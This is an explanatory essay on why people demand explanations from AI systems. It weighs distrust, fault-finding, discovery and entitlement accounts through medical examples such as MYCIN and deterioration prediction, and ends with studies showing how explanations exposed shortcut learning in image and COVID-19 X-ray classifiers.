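# Why people demand explainable AI: distrust of the engineering, a wish to learn from the model, and other accounts

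## What is being asked for when people ask an AI system to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research and practice that tries to explain to people why a system produces its outputs. It exists largely because of machine learning, in which a procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit past data, instead of engineers writing the program's rules. The resulting *model* may predict very well and yet be impossible to understand by reading those numbers. ResNet, a common image classifier, has about 50 million internal numbers and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture, as Gilpin, Bau and colleagues note in *Explaining Explanations* (2018). Engineers, doctors, regulators and members of the public all ask for explainable models, but they do not all want the same thing.

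Up to 5% of hospitalised patients experience clinical deterioration, an acute worsening that sharply raises the short-term risk of death or serious harm. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* reports that machine-learning models often predict it better than the simple rule-based scores in common use, but still raise many false alarms. One model, eCARTv5, outperformed two widely used scores, but the first limitation its developers list in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* is that models of this type are "complex and difficult to interpret". Suppose a hospital is considering such a model, and four people ask "why?" about it.

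The manager who must decide whether to buy it wants to know why the hospital should rely on it. A good answer describes the model's record: how many deteriorating patients it catches, how many false alarms the night staff would have to answer, whether anyone has tried it on patients like these. She might also ask whether patients do better where staff use it, since, as the eCARTv5 developers concede, a model can separate high-risk from low-risk patients well and still save nobody. An account of why one patient scored high on Tuesday would hardly help her. (She may also want something to show other people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) counts justifying a system's outputs to customers and clients among the uses managers have for explanations.)

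The engineer already knows from the model's overall record that it makes errors. He wants to know why it missed a particular patient, and a useful answer leads him to something he can fix, such as software that recorded a missing blood test as normal.

The medical researcher suspects that the model has detected a warning sign nobody has described. She needs a general pattern, in medical terms, that she can test on other patients. Even a complete answer from the engineer could be useless to her, because a pattern can be real inside the model and reflect only how one hospital keeps its records. But she can get a good hypothesis from a model that is too unreliable for the manager to buy.

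A patient who had to wait because the model ranked him low asks why. He wants reasons about his own case that he can check and dispute, so he needs to know whether the model had the right records and what would have moved him up the list. Telling him that the model is usually right does not answer these questions. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes affected people as wanting to contest a system or seek recourse, and calls the questions he would ask "Why Not" and "How to be That".

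These requests are better sorted by the question being asked than by the job of the person asking it. The same doctor will want an overview of a model when she first learns to use it and the reasons for a single score when she treats a patient. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not theirs.

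### The basic terms

An *explanation* is an account, given to a person, of why a model produced an output or how the model works in general. "The alert went off because her breathing quickened while her blood pressure fell" explains one output. "The model depends mostly on vital signs and very little on age" explains the model in general.

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. An example is a scoring card that assigns two points for a fast pulse and three for low blood pressure, with a doctor called at a total of five. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict version of this test, in which a person works through every step from the inputs and the model's numbers to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton adds that no family of models passes automatically. A rule list with thousands of entries may be harder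 to follow than a small neural network.

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after training. For the hospital model, it might be a list of the readings that raised a patient's score the most, which is called feature attribution. The main appeal of a post-hoc explanation is that it leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, but because it is separate from the model, it can be wrong when the model is right. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* used this possibility to design a study in which clinicians saw cases from a deterioration model built at a hospital in Queensland. Every prediction was accurate, but the accompanying explanations varied in how correct they were.

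Explanations also involve a trade-off between completeness and ease of understanding. Gilpin and colleagues point out that printing all of a neural network's numbers and operations would describe it completely, but no one could use the result, while the explanations people find easiest often predict the model's behaviour poorly. They consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand where the simplification fails.

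*Reliability* is how often a system gives correct outputs under the conditions in which people use it. If the hospital model correctly sorts 90 of every 100 patients on the wards where it runs, its reliability there is 90%. *Robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps working when its inputs or conditions change, for instance when the hospital buys new monitors or fills up during flu season. Writers often combine the two; *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) treats them as a single requirement to maintain performance regardless of the parameters or input data. The distinction matters because a model can be reliable in the hospital that built it and fail at one in the next town.

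Neither property follows from interpretability. A scoring card can be short, clear and badly wrong. Leblanc (2023) writes in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that an interpretable model offers "clarity, not a guarantee".

A *specification* is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check. "Raise an alert within one minute of systolic blood pressure falling below 90" is a specification. Engineers can test a system against it or, in some cases, prove that the system complies, which is called formal verification. The hospital actually wants to be warned about patients who are in trouble, but that request is too imprecise to be a specification.

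### Explanation before machine learning

People were asking AI systems to explain themselves before today's opaque models existed. In the 1970s and early 1980s, AI researchers built *expert systems*, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Preece, Harborne and colleagues report in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) that the builders soon found they needed explanations both to develop and test the systems and to win users' trust.

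Both reasons appear in the history of MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its main developer, Edward Shortliffe, first added a command called RULE for debugging, which displayed the code of whichever rule the program was applying. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team then realized at its weekly meetings that displaying the rule in English would give a physician some justification for the question on the screen.

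Randall Davis, who joined later, turned RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW. Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a sample session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists what it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, and shows the rule that connects these facts to a conclusion, with a strength of 0.8. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning, from the organism's category to its identity. When the physician asks HOW the program established the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

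People could read every step of MYCIN's reasoning, but its explanations still disappointed them because they did not always answer the questions people had. Many rules left out the medical reasons that made them good rules. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give the example of a rule that recommends two antibiotics together without mentioning that the drugs reinforce each other against the infection, which an expert would know but a student would not. They also complained that MYCIN's explanations were "customized to neither the questioner's objectives nor characteristics". The four questioners at the hospital could make the same complaint.

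The MYCIN team also collected evidence about demand for explanation. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, at 1.42, and "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" rated second to last, at −0.45. These ratings don't show that physicians valued explanation above accuracy, because a physician can care a great deal about the error rate without requiring perfection. The sample was also narrow. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians, from a group with a 41% response rate.

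Looking back, the MYCIN team listed five overlapping reasons for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Under persuasion, they argued that physicians have to understand the grounds for a program's advice because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do with it. This reason doesn't fit very well under either testing or trust, and it would apply to good advice as much as to bad.

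### Incompleteness, and several aims under one name

Neural networks revived the question and made it harder, since they contain no rules to translate into English. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the best-known general answer in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They begin by arguing that a system doesn't need to explain itself if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples of systems that run without explanation include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

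In other cases, they argue, the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness* in how people have formulated the problem, meaning that something matters that nobody has managed to write into the model's objective or its tests. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. A 30% risk of deterioration is likewise uncertain but well defined. The eCARTv5 study contains a case of incompleteness in how deterioration was defined, which higher performance figures would not have fixed. Its developers could not tell from their data which transfers to intensive care were unexpected and which were planned, and they acknowledge that this may have affected how well their performance figures capture true deterioration.

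Doshi-Velez and Kim give five kinds of case:

- In science, people want knowledge and have no complete way of stating what would count as knowledge.
- In safety, engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, or a bias may be one that nobody thought to look for.
- Sometimes the objective is only a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims at lower cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment.
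- Sometimes two well-defined goals conflict, such as privacy and accurate prediction, and nobody knows the exact terms of the trade.

This seems to explain why people so often still have questions after a system gets a high test score, because the score covers only what someone specified. It is a weaker argument for explanations in particular. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves call explanation one of several ways to make the gaps visible, and a better objective or a longer trial might work as well. Their exemption for well-validated systems also gives considerable support to the view that better engineering would end the demand for explanations. It supports that view much less in science, where a researcher would still not know what the warning sign was after a long record of correct predictions.

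Lipton had started from a similar idea a year earlier. The usual measures of a model are calculated only from its predictions and the right answers, so people who also ask for interpretability must want something those measures leave out. He found several such aims in the literature: trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model will carry over to new situations, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. He concluded that "interpretability" does not name a single concept, and that anyone who claims it for a model should say which sense they mean.

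"The Mythos of Model Interpretability" points out that if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". But trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If a hospital's model fails only where doctors fail too, the hospital loses nothing by relying on it. If it fails on patients whom any nurse would have flagged, someone should keep watching it, even if its average accuracy is high.

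### Four accounts and two questions

This report considers four competing accounts of why people demand explanations of AI systems. On the *distrust account*, they doubt how engineers built and tested the system, so better engineering would remove the need for explanations. On the *fault-finding account*, they want explanations because these reveal errors that tests miss. On the *discovery account*, they want to learn about the world from the model. On the *entitlement account*, those who use a system to make decisions owe an explanation to the people affected, however reliable the system is.

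Arguments among the four easily go wrong by confusing why people ask for explanations with whether they need them. The first question is psychological, and surveys and experiments can bear on it. The second is about justification, so it depends on what explanations accomplish and what people owe one another. The answers can differ for the same person. The manager may ask for an explanation out of distrust when a good trial would serve her better. The patient may never ask, because nobody told him that a model had ranked him, but the hospital may still owe him an answer. The physicians' survey shows what 146 doctors said they wanted in about 1980, but not whether their patients would have been better off if the doctors had got it.

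The distrust account makes a psychological claim, that people ask for explanations because they doubt the engineering, and a claim about justification, that better engineering would remove the need for explanations. The second claim follows from the first only if nothing besides that doubt gives people a reason to ask.

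## The view that the demand for explanation comes from distrust of the engineering

The distrust account begins with an ordinary fact about experts. Someone who doubts a mechanic's diagnosis asks him to explain it, while someone who has used the same good mechanic for twenty years mostly just hands over the keys. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. People who ask for an explanation of an AI system want assurance that it will work. This is a psychological claim.
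2. They ask for an explanation because that is a familiar way to get assurance from human experts. This is also psychological.
3. Validation, which means testing a system on cases like those it will meet in use, gives the assurance more directly. This is a normative claim, about which evidence ought to convince people.
4. If people trusted engineers to have built and validated the system well, they would therefore stop asking for explanations. This is a psychological prediction.
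5. They would be right to stop, because they would have everything they needed. This is normative.

Defenders of the view mostly argue that validation gives better assurance than explanation does. Even if they are right about that, the rest of their argument can fail, as it seems to for the patient who wants to know why the model ranked him low.

In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan makes the normative claim that interpretability is a means to other ends, and that people who can reach those ends another way don't need it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel discussion, makes the psychological claim that doctors and patients often want to know that a model "is adequately tested and behaves reliably", and that technical detail about how it works might not help them. The institute cites no survey for this,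 so it is a plausible guess about motives. The guess fits the hospital manager well but hardly applies to the medical researcher.

### Two meanings of "crutch"

If the distrust account is right, explanations could be a temporary aid that people can put aside once testing improves, or a comforting substitute for testing, in which case people who have them may never get round to the tests. A hospital with a half-tested model for predicting patient deterioration would have reason to show staff the explanations until the trial ends if they are a temporary aid, but to remove them now if they are a substitute for testing.

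Boris Babic, a philosopher on the 2022 panel, gave an example that supports the harsh reading. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says it was because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The clerk's reason fits the facts of the case, but it is a guess made afterwards. Babic was criticizing post-hoc methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to an opaque model's outputs for inputs close to a single case and uses the simple model as the explanation. He added that LIME's explanation of a case can change when new data arrive.

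Two medical reviews raise related worries. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes people using post-hoc explanations to restore confidence when a model is given unfamiliar data, although the explanations are themselves unstable and may add to the uncertainty. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make a system's wrong predictions harder to recognise. The same evidence suggests that explanations might not make users more likely to follow the system. This weakens the harsh reading, because explanations offer little comfort if they don't change what people do.

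The harsh reading is right only if explanations also displace testing. Flaws in individual explanations can't establish this, because it is a claim about how hospitals and developers behave. A hospital can run a trial and show explanations at the same time. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues for doing both, on the grounds that even an approximate explanation can improve clinicians' working understanding of a system and make clinician and system more accurate together. The mild reading is easier to defend, because it requires only that good validation would eventually do the job better than explanations.

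### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London uses the history of medicine to argue for validation. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They also had good evidence that lithium stabilises mood, and they have used it for about half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

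London also describes the reverse, where doctors had an appealing explanation but bad results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than the control group, so researchers stopped the trial early.

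London thinks the value of an explanation depends on how completely people understand the causes at work in a field. A structural engineer's explanation of why a bridge will stand is a good reason to drive across it, because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical knowledge is much less complete, so a convincing explanation of why a treatment works is weaker evidence than a trial. Where understanding is poor, he argues, a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice", because patients die of the extra errors.

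*Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives reason to doubt the reply that experienced doctors will notice when a model's reasoning makes no medical sense. In it, London writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue the statistical methods that often beat them.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They describe how current explanation methods can fail and mislead decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal validation, on data from the setting where developers built the model, and external validation, on data from elsewhere, as "a more direct means" to the goals people associate with explainability. They also caution against making explainability a requirement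 for clinical use. But they give this advice "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", so better methods would weaken their case but not London's, which rests on how little anyone knows about the causes of disease.

Defenders of validation often compare AI to prescription drugs. Babic pointed out that patients take medicines without knowing the biological pathway because they rely on the regulatory process. But that process includes trials before approval and monitoring afterwards, and many AI systems have had neither, so patients are right to distrust those systems. In its summary of a Fortune article, We Count's *What's Wrong with "Explainable A.I."* reports that deep-learning algorithms in health care rarely go through anything as rigorous as drug approval.

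London would agree with much of this. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which it has been validated, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to test systems on data from varied settings, run trials that compare them with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, and keep auditing them after deployment. The drug analogy is good support for the claim that people could do without explanations once such arrangements exist, but it gives them no reason to stop asking for explanations before then.

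### Reliability as a reason to believe

People can have good reason to trust something they don't understand, such as aspirin. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a theory of why, called *computational reliabilism* after the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Its example is dose-AI, a system that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way nobody can follow. On their account, medical staff are justified in believing that today's dose is right if dose-AI gives trustworthy results most of the time.

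Staff then need a way to know that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma borrow four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can check outputs against known solutions and experimental data. They can also run a robustness analysis, which helps show whether a result reflects real features of the problem or is an artefact of the model. Users can look at the history of successful and failed implementations, and experts in the field can judge whether the outputs make sense. In medicine, Durán and Jongsma put the most weight on the experts, partly because reliability varies from place to place. They say that Watson for Oncology, a system that advises on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

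They also argue that explanation can't replace this evidence. Suppose a second program lists the size, shape and colour of a mole as the features a skin-cancer model relied on. The doctor can't follow how the second program works either, so she has to decide whether to believe it. A third program to explain the second would raise the same problem. Eventually she must rely on a record of correct results, and she could have done that with the skin-cancer model from the start.

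This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations alone. It has much less force against interpretable models, because a doctor who adds up a scoring card herself needs no second program to explain the result. Durán and Jongsma also weaken their position with a contradiction. They say computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later list transparency as useful evidence and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. It is more defensible to treat an explanation as one piece of evidence among several, in which case the disagreement with the fault-finding account is only about how much it adds.

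Durán and Jongsma conclude that an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its output without justifying any particular action. For example, an algorithm might reliably detect when a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups are trying to be safe, and the algorithm's accuracy doesn't settle which is right. The doctors mostly need to explain their choice of treatment to the parents, and they can do that without knowing how the algorithm works.

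### Running the model as often as you like

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the boldest claim on this side. He argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system, while being able to run it at will is both. He distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

- At level 0, a person does not know that the model exists.
- At level 1, she knows about it but can run it only in a limited way.
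- At level 2, she can run it on any data she likes but can't see inside.
- At level 3, she can also understand how it works.

For Shen, trusting a model always means trusting it to do something in particular, which he calls a *contract*. A contract names the tasks, the kind of data the model will face and what counts as success. Trustworthiness is then a conditional probability:

P(the model succeeds on the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

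The evidence consists of what Shen calls behaviour certificates, each of which pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the model will do. Examples include a test result and a mathematical proof that rearranging the inputs never changes the output.

The main result follows almost immediately from these definitions. Trust depends on how the model will behave, and a person with level 2 access can run it on any task and data, so she can collect the evidence she needs without looking inside. Shen argues that level 3 knowledge alone is usually not enough for complex models. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned of one program that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Scientists test theories by experiment for the same reason.

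The result follows so directly from the definitions that the argument depends on whether they describe the situations in which people ask for explanations, and often they don't. The hospital's engineers may have level 2 access, but the patient is at level 1 at best, and at level 0 if nobody told him about the model. He can't run it ten thousand times himself, so he can only decide whether to believe the hospital when it says that someone did. Shen recognises this problem and separates trust in a tool from trust in the people who use it. One country can be quite sure that another's nuclear weapons work without trusting that country to have them. Shen says regulation and openness about engineering practices will be crucial for trust in the people, but he doesn't treat the subject fully.

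The contract also has to be precise, but people often can't write down everything they want, which was Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompleteness. Shen concedes that interpretability handles a vague contract better and can need much less data. He would still prefer that people work harder to define their aims in measurable terms. That is good advice for defining clinical deterioration but less promising for fairness, since Shen notes that researchers have defined it in dozens of ways, some of which contradict each other.

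Even with a precise contract, someone must judge whether the validation was adequate. Shen notes that developers of early medical models often got good results at one hospital and wrongly concluded that the model would work at another. To catch this error in advance, a reviewer would have to ask how the two hospitals differ and whether the model depends on any of those differences. The second question is a request for an explanation. Testing the model at the second hospital would also answer it, so an explanation is most useful to the reviewer when that test is expensive, slow or impossible. How often that is the case depends on what testing can prove.

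### Two markers for the same cancer

The blogger George Hosu describes a thought experiment in which the explanation people like best comes with slightly worse performance. A model identifies cancerous cells in microscope images of tissue, and can use two protein clusters, A and B, to do so. Cluster A identifies cancerous cells with an AUC of 0.99, and cluster B with an AUC of 0.989. Both clusters are present in nearly every cancerous cell that the model correctly identifies. But B is big, black and ugly, and looks like cancer to a doctor, while even the best oncologist can hardly tell A from harmless tissue.

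AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a model will give a higher score to a randomly chosen cancerous cell than to a randomly chosen healthy one. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Given 1,000 random pairs of one cancerous and one healthy cell, a model using A would on average order 990 pairs correctly, and a model using B would order 989 correctly.

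Suppose an explanation method now shows that the model gives 51% of the weight to A and 49% to B. A doctor objects that B should obviously count for more. Engineers could adjust the model to satisfy her, but it would then make slightly more errors. Hosu expects most readers to refuse, since the only gain is that the model matches a human hunch. He then asks why anyone would accept a larger and unknown loss of accuracy for the sake of explainability in general. He argues that developers could usually have used the research and computing time they spend on making a model explainable to make it more accurate.

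The example clearly separates how plausible an explanation is from how well a model performs. The history of radical mastectomy shows that confusing the two is a real danger, because surgeons kept to the theory that looked right. But the example isn't a case of choosing between accuracy and explanation. One reader replied to Hosu that the model relying on A is explainable, because anyone can see that it uses A and check that A predicts cancer slightly better, and that people simply don't like the explanation. The doctor could make her mistake, and the engineers could correct it, only because they knew which markers the model used.

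Hosu's thought experiment also leaves out the uncertainty that makes the choice hard in practice. In it, researchers measure the AUCs by cross-validation, repeatedly training a model on most of a data set and testing it on the rest. This shows how the model performs on more data of the same kind, but not whether A will still indicate cancer when another laboratory prepares the tissue differently. Pathologists' preference for B isn't evidence if they merely find B ugly, but if they have seen B in tumours for decades, that experience is evidence that B will still indicate cancer, and a difference of 0.001 might not outweigh it. So the thought experiment supports validation over plausibility only if the validation covers the conditions in which doctors will use the model. Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, also dispute that explainable models have to be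 less accurate.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

Asking AI for an explanation seems natural because people ask one another for explanations all the time, but several critics of explainable AI argue that the ones people give are not very good. In a 2017 talk reported in Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, said that people make a decision first and generate an explanation when asked, and that the explanation may not be the true one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has likewise argued against demanding explanations from AI systems on the ground that people can't explain how they do most things either.

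Norvig illustrated the point with a loan. If a lender turns him down and cites too little collateral, that may be the real reason, or the lender may have disliked the colour of his skin. He can't tell which from the explanation. An auditor who looks at the lender's decisions across many cases can detect a bias that no single decision would reveal. Norvig still thought it good to have the explanation as well as the checks, so he only partly supports the distrust account. He didn't mention that even if an audit could show that the lender discriminates, an applicant still wouldn't know whether he had been turned down for that reason.

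In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people apply a double standard, expecting an unrealistic level of transparency from automated decisions because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They want automated systems to give the kind of explanation that people already accept from each other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this explanation from the intentional stance, which explains an action by beliefs and goals rather than by processes in the brain. For example, a bank clerk who refuses a loan might say that the applicant seemed unlikely to repay it. By the same standard, an automated lender should provide a similar reason but need not describe its internal structure.

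Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the double-standard charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Hill grants the first premise for the sake of argument but rejects the second because he thinks the hidden processes differ in a relevant way. He argues that those behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people have a fair idea of what others will and won't do. AI systems differ greatly from one another and change quickly. Hill argues that an AI system might therefore discriminate in a way nobody has thought to look for, whereas a biased loan officer will be biased in familiar ways.

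This explains why a short test can be enough for a person. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then licenses him to drive for decades. She never sees him meet a horse on the road, but she knows how people who can handle traffic generally react to horses. She has no such background knowledge about a new kind of self-driving car, so she learns much less from watching it drive well for the same length of time. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in certain kinds of situations.

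Hill's reply shows that people and AI need not be treated equally just because they are equally transparent. It is less of a problem for the distrust account, because his concern is whether opaque systems are safe and predictable. He allows that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed as slowly as people do and that people had observed for a long time, so a long record could substitute for an explanation. The British Psychological Society, discussing research on the same double standard, also expects that a solid track record would ease concerns about an algorithm. But it adds that the critics' argument concerns algorithms that are *more accurate* than people, and that someone has to demonstrate this greater accuracy for each use.

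Hinton's more recent remarks also fit this view. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". This is consistent with judging systems by performance, since tests might show whether control works. But it means that good performance so far isn't enough for him when the next system will be more powerful than any before it.

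### Would the demand fade?

If the distrust account is right, excellent validation would make people lose interest in explanations, but only if they trusted the testers as well as the results. Regulators and researchers test vaccines very thoroughly, and a sizeable minority of people still refuse them. Someone who distrusts the institutions that run the trials won't find another trial reassuring. Most people who accept vaccines have never read a trial report either, and rely on the word of doctors and regulators.

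People may also often have to rely on trust, even when they would prefer an explanation. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search. The explainer must find a concept in her own network that the listener already shares, then build a path from it to the new idea. In the simplest version, every concept connects to every other and the explainer tries them one at a time. If she has N concepts and the listener shares K of them, she needs N/(K + 1) tries on average. With 1,000 concepts, that is 100 tries if they share 9 and 10 tries if they share 99. Since each try takes time, both sides may sensibly give up before they find a connection, even if they are honest and keen to succeed.

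This supports the distrust account up to a point, because it makes demanding an explanation in every case unreasonable. But Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute. A person who accepts a result on trust can't connect it to what she already knows, so she has trouble adapting it or using it independently. A nurse who trusts an alert will go to the right bed, and if she also knows that falling blood pressure triggered it, she will know what to check there.

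Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, allows for both points. He argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it threatens two purposes: ensuring that a model works beyond the data used to build it, and getting the best decisions from clinician and model together. Validating the model on its own serves the first purpose well. For the second, the nurse's understanding also matters, so she could reasonably keep wanting explanations from a model whose reliability she had never doubted.

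Clinicians' preferences also complicate London's charge of lethal prejudice. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. Even an accurate model can't help patients if staff ignore it. London could answer that staff should learn to prefer the accurate model, and sometimes he will be right. But his own standard is patient outcomes, so a hospital applying it would have to compare the two systems as its staff actually use them.

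## The view that explanations find faults that tests miss

On the fault-finding account, people who distrust an AI system are often right to, and looking inside it is part of good engineering. Bridge inspectors look for cracks even when lorries have been crossing safely, because a cracked bridge can carry traffic for years before it falls. People who hold this view mostly want the testing that London recommends as well, but they disagree with the distrust account about whether good testing would find every fault that an explanation finds.

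### Shortcuts

Developers usually test a model on data that they held back from its training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't catch one that relies on a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but not in general. The held-back data contain the same pattern, so the model still scores well.

In an invented example, a hospital takes half its chest X-rays with a fixed machine and half with a portable one, which staff wheel to patients too ill to walk. Pneumonia appears in 80% of the portable X-rays and 10% of the others. A model that uses only the type of machine, and predicts pneumonia for every portable X-ray, will be right 85% of the time. It will score about the same on held-out X-rays from the same hospital, and testing it on a million more would only measure that figure more precisely. Its score will fall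 at a hospital that uses its machines differently.

Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse who became famous around 1900 because he seemed to be able to count, but was responding to cues from his questioners. The best-known example in AI comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older statistical technique called Fisher vectors. Both had excellent test scores on categories such as "horse".

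The team then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a form of feature attribution that works backwards from a model's output and divides that output among the pixels, producing a heat map of the picture. The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's highlighted mostly the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's classification changed from "car" to "horse".

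*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked the tags for many years. Testing the model on horse photographs from elsewhere could have exposed the fault, but apparently nobody tried this, and they had no reason to because the scores were good.

Looking at heat maps wasn't always enough either. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through them by hand for all 20 categories and still missed a fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so developers padded the edges of the others. Aeroplane photographs are mostly blue sky, which made their padding recognisable, and the network had come to use it to identify aeroplanes. The team found this only with a program that groups similar heat maps, so that a person can review a handful of strategies instead of thousands of pictures. For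 the Fisher vector model's horses, the program found four strategies, each relying on a different feature: a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020 many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the way these groups collected their data made shortcuts almost inevitable. The groups had often taken the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and the rest from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to tell which patients had COVID-19.

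The three researchers built a dataset of this kind. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 from a single American hospital. They trained networks like the published ones, which did very well on held-back X-rays but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the others showed a similar drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region.

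Heat maps, which suggested what the networks were using, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the picture, and the image's edges. The researchers then trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and it often changed the letters and borders as well as the lungs. Finally, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Very few of 1,000 random swaps of the same size had as large an effect.

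An ordinary test on data from another hospital, the external validation that Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, revealed the problem first, although this study is often cited in favour of explanation. The explanations then identified the cause, which developers need to know to repair the model or collect better data. They also showed that the external test had overstated how well the networks detected disease. The networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, so this shortcut would still have worked in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, and that external testing alone might miss a faulty model.

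A defender of the distrust account could answer that the fault was in the data, and that engineers can check data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes one such check. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can tell a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection made by computer scientists. It found neither in three collections put together by medical professionals. But each detective finds only the shortcut its makers thought of, and DeGrave's networks were using several cues at once.

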